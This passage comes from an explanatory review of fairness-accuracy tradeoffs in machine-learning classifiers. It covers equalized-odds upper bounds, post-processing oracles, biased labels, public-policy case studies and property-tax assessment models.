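The paper compared its estimate of the best achievable accuracy with the results of FairGBM and of group-specific thresholds applied to a LightGBM model, using Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset. Both methods were considerably less accurate than the estimated optimum at the same equalized odds gap.

This shortfall concerns demographic parity, so it does not belong on a plot of equalized odds, which has a different optimal frontier. In the lending example, the best accuracy is 68 percent under exact demographic parity and 71 percent under exact equalized odds. A lender that accepts the best-scoring half of each group satisfies demographic parity but has an equalized-odds violation of 0.09.

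Even for demographic parity, the estimated frontier may be too high. Group thresholds are optimal for this criterion if the estimated probabilities are correct, so the frontier is what well-chosen thresholds on those probabilities would achieve. If thresholds on LightGBM scores fall far short of it, the scores may be much worse than the estimated probabilities, the thresholds may be poorly chosen, or the estimated probabilities may be overconfident.

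Overconfident models inflate the estimated optimal accuracy, because the method calculates it from their probabilities without checking them against outcomes. If the models gave the lending applicants scores of 0.85 and 0.15, the estimated optimum under exact parity would be 71 percent, three points more than any classifier could reach. The published algorithm trains the models and builds the histograms from the same records, which makes overconfidence more likely, although calibration should reduce it. The solver can instead make the estimated frontier too low, because for γ above zero it may stop at a local optimum.

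### An upper bound for equalized odds

*Fairness vs Performance* also finds an optimal frontier using a near Bayes-optimal predictor, but its theorem handles only one fairness measure at a time, so it excludes equalized odds. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, calculated an upper bound that covers equalized odds.

With two groups, a classifier's accuracy and equalized odds violation depend on only four numbers, the true and false positive rates in each group. The best four numbers are easy to find, but without further limits they give close to 100 percent accuracy at every violation. The features limit which rates are possible. For example, if the features carried no information about group or outcome, all four rates would have to be equal.

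A theorem by David Blackwell turns this limit into an infinite list of inequalities. The algorithm first finds the best rates without any of them. It then adds the inequality that these rates violate most and solves again, for up to 20 rounds. Leaving out inequalities can only make the answer too optimistic, so the result is an upper bound on the optimum, apart from errors in the estimated probabilities.

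On Adult and COMPAS, exponentiated gradient and FairProjection, a post-processing method, came close to this bound when they started from a nearly Bayes-optimal classifier. The true optimum lies between the bound and the best result, so it must be close to both. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing new fairness methods on these standard datasets brings diminishing returns.

The classifiers were trained on the whole dataset and tested on records drawn from it. This treats the dataset as the entire population and removes sampling error, which is appropriate for checking whether a method can reach the optimum in principle, but it does not show how close the method would come on new people.

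### An oracle for one model's scores

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) tested post-processing on new people. Their method searches each group's ROC hull for the true and false positive rates that give the highest accuracy within the fairness limits, much like the linear program of Cruz and Hardt. It can also limit gaps in precision between groups (predictive parity). Precision is a ratio of rates, which makes the problem nonlinear, so the method tries many target values for precision and solves a linear program for each.

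In each run, Jiang and Dobriban used 30 percent of the data to train a small neural network, 35 percent to set the post-processing and 35 percent to test the result. They averaged the results over 50 random seeds. For comparison, they ran the same search directly on the test set. No lender could use this "oracle", because it uses the test outcomes, but it shows the best accuracy available from the network's scores.

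The main experiments limited the gaps in acceptance rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision to 0.05 at once. The table also includes an earlier method, from *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, which limited only the two equalized-odds gaps.

| Dataset and groups | Classifier | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
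| COMPAS, two racial groups | Unconstrained | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| | Four limits, Jiang and Dobriban | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Four limits, oracle | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Equalized odds only | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| ACSIncome, men and women | Unconstrained | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | Four limits, Jiang and Dobriban | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | Four limits, oracle | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | Equalized odds only | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
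| ACSIncome, five racial groups | Unconstrained | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| | Four limits, Jiang and Dobriban | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | Four limits, oracle | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | Equalized odds only | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The new method came within about one point of the oracle on COMPAS and matched it on ACSIncome. The lender therefore loses little accuracy by having to set its rule on one sample and apply it to another.

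The large drops in accuracy from the unconstrained model come from requiring equal precision as well as equalized odds. Equal precision conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ, so requiring both rules out most useful classifiers. With five racial groups, the four limits together lowered accuracy by ten points, to 69 percent, while always predicting the larger class gives about 63 percent. Limiting equalized odds alone lowered accuracy by about one point on each task, though it left a violation of 0.09 on COMPAS. Jiang and Dobriban did not report an oracle for equalized odds alone, but such an oracle could hardly have regained much more than that one point.

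Their result still allows for a large gap between the tested methods and the true optimum, because the oracle can use only one model's scores. In the two-group example, the best accuracy an oracle could get from classifier P's scores at a violation of 0.05 is 0.794, but another classifier with better scores reached 0.805. The network's scores on ACSIncome probably left similar room for improvement. The network was 79 percent accurate, while LightGBM reached 82 percent on the same task in the FairGBM experiments, although the two studies may have prepared the data differently. That difference is larger than the accuracy lost by limiting equalized odds violations.

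### When the labels are biased

All these estimates take the recorded outcomes as correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers often cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then use the same labels to measure accuracy. They varied the amount and type of bias in controlled experiments. When they accounted for label bias in the evaluation, fairness and accuracy were no longer in tension, and fairness often improved accuracy.

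For example, suppose groups a and b each have 100 people, 50 of whom are qualified. The records wrongly list 25 of group b's qualified people as unqualified, and a classifier can identify those 25 from the features, perhaps because they all live in one neighbourhood. One classifier accepts everyone who is truly qualified, and another accepts everyone recorded as qualified.

| Classifier | Labels used to measure it | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Equalized-odds violation |
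|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the truly qualified | Recorded | 87.5% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accepts the truly qualified | True | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the records | Recorded | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Follows the records | True | 87.5% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under demographic parity, the first classifier is better on both accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates, but the recorded labels make it seem to give up 12.5 points of accuracy to close that gap. Under equalized odds, the violation also depends on the labels. Here the recorded labels show no tradeoff, and the classifier that rejects half of group b's qualified people looks perfect. Biased labels can therefore make an equalized-odds frontier wrong on both axes, so correcting only the accuracy would not fix it.

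Wick and colleagues support the argument only with synthetic data. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected to this, and to their training method's assumption that the unlabelled data are fair. *How to Be Fair?*, a later theoretical study, adds that minimizing a fairness measure does not always lead to the fairest outcome, and that the right method depends on the type of bias.

On real data, researchers need independent evidence of how the labels are wrong. Label error is a serious concern for COMPAS, which records rearrests instead of new offences. It is less of a concern for Adult and ACSIncome, whose labels come from reported income. Those labels may reflect unfair pay, but they are not obviously wrong about who earned more than $50,000.

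### Small losses in public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) looked for the tradeoff in programmes that can help only a fixed number of people or places. Three of its four cases came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site.

| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
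|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | White and non-white people | 0.84 |
| San Jose, California | Rental properties for safety inspections | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students too old for their grade and others | 0.71 |
| DonorsChoose, United States | 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding goal | Poorer schools and others | 0.83 |

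Rodolfa and colleagues measured performance by precision among the selected cases, and fairness by the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, as in equal opportunity. They chose group thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one, so the results include the effect of conditions changing over time.

Without an adjustment, the disparities were large. In Johnson County, the true positive rate was about 50 percent higher for white people. Group thresholds greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. Changes this small make a large loss unlikely, although high p-values alone would not prove that there was no loss.

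The limit on how many people a programme can help may explain much of this result. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a programme selects only the highest scorers, people just below the cutoff are almost as likely to need help as those just above it. Replacing some of one group's selections with people from another group then hardly affects precision. They expect precision to fall more when a programme can help more people, or when the model predicts much less well for one group.

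Ordinary accuracy would have been even less sensitive. In El Salvador, the model chose 10,000 of about 300,000 students. A one-point fall in precision would mean 100 fewer correct selections, which adds 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, so accuracy would fall by only 0.07 points.

The study is good evidence that classifiers can achieve equal opportunity with little loss of accuracy when resources are scarce. It is weaker evidence about equalized odds on benchmark tasks, because Rodolfa and colleagues did not equalize false positive rates and most of these tasks let the classifier accept any number of people.

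### Better data instead of a constraint

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, published in May 2026, examined US property taxes, which are based on officials' estimates of each home's value. These assessments tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. The study measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessment and sale price, and unfairness by how regressive the assessments were. This is a regression task with no groups, true positives or false positives, so the results don't directly apply to equalized odds.

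Using data on 26 million sales, the researchers added information to assessment models in two experiments. In the first, they compared models that used three property characteristics with models that used all available characteristics. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In the second, they added census data about the neighbourhood to models based on existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

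Neither experiment imposed a fairness constraint. Adding features can raise the best achievable frontier, so a model can improve on both measures even if every point on the new frontier still involves a tradeoff. However, successful appeals can make assessments more accurate overall but less fair, because owners of expensive homes appeal more often, which makes the assessments more regressive. The researchers acknowledge that gains in both accuracy and fairness may be rarer where assessors already use nearly the best possible models.

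To test how data quality affects equalized odds, Wang and colleagues deleted each feature value with a probability of 10, 50 or 70 percent for women in Adult and Black defendants in COMPAS, and 10 percent for men and white defendants. They then filled each gap with the feature's most common value. As the difference in missing data between groups grew, both the upper bound and the frontier of exponentiated gradient fell. No fairness method could have used the remaining features to recover the accuracy lost from the upper bound.
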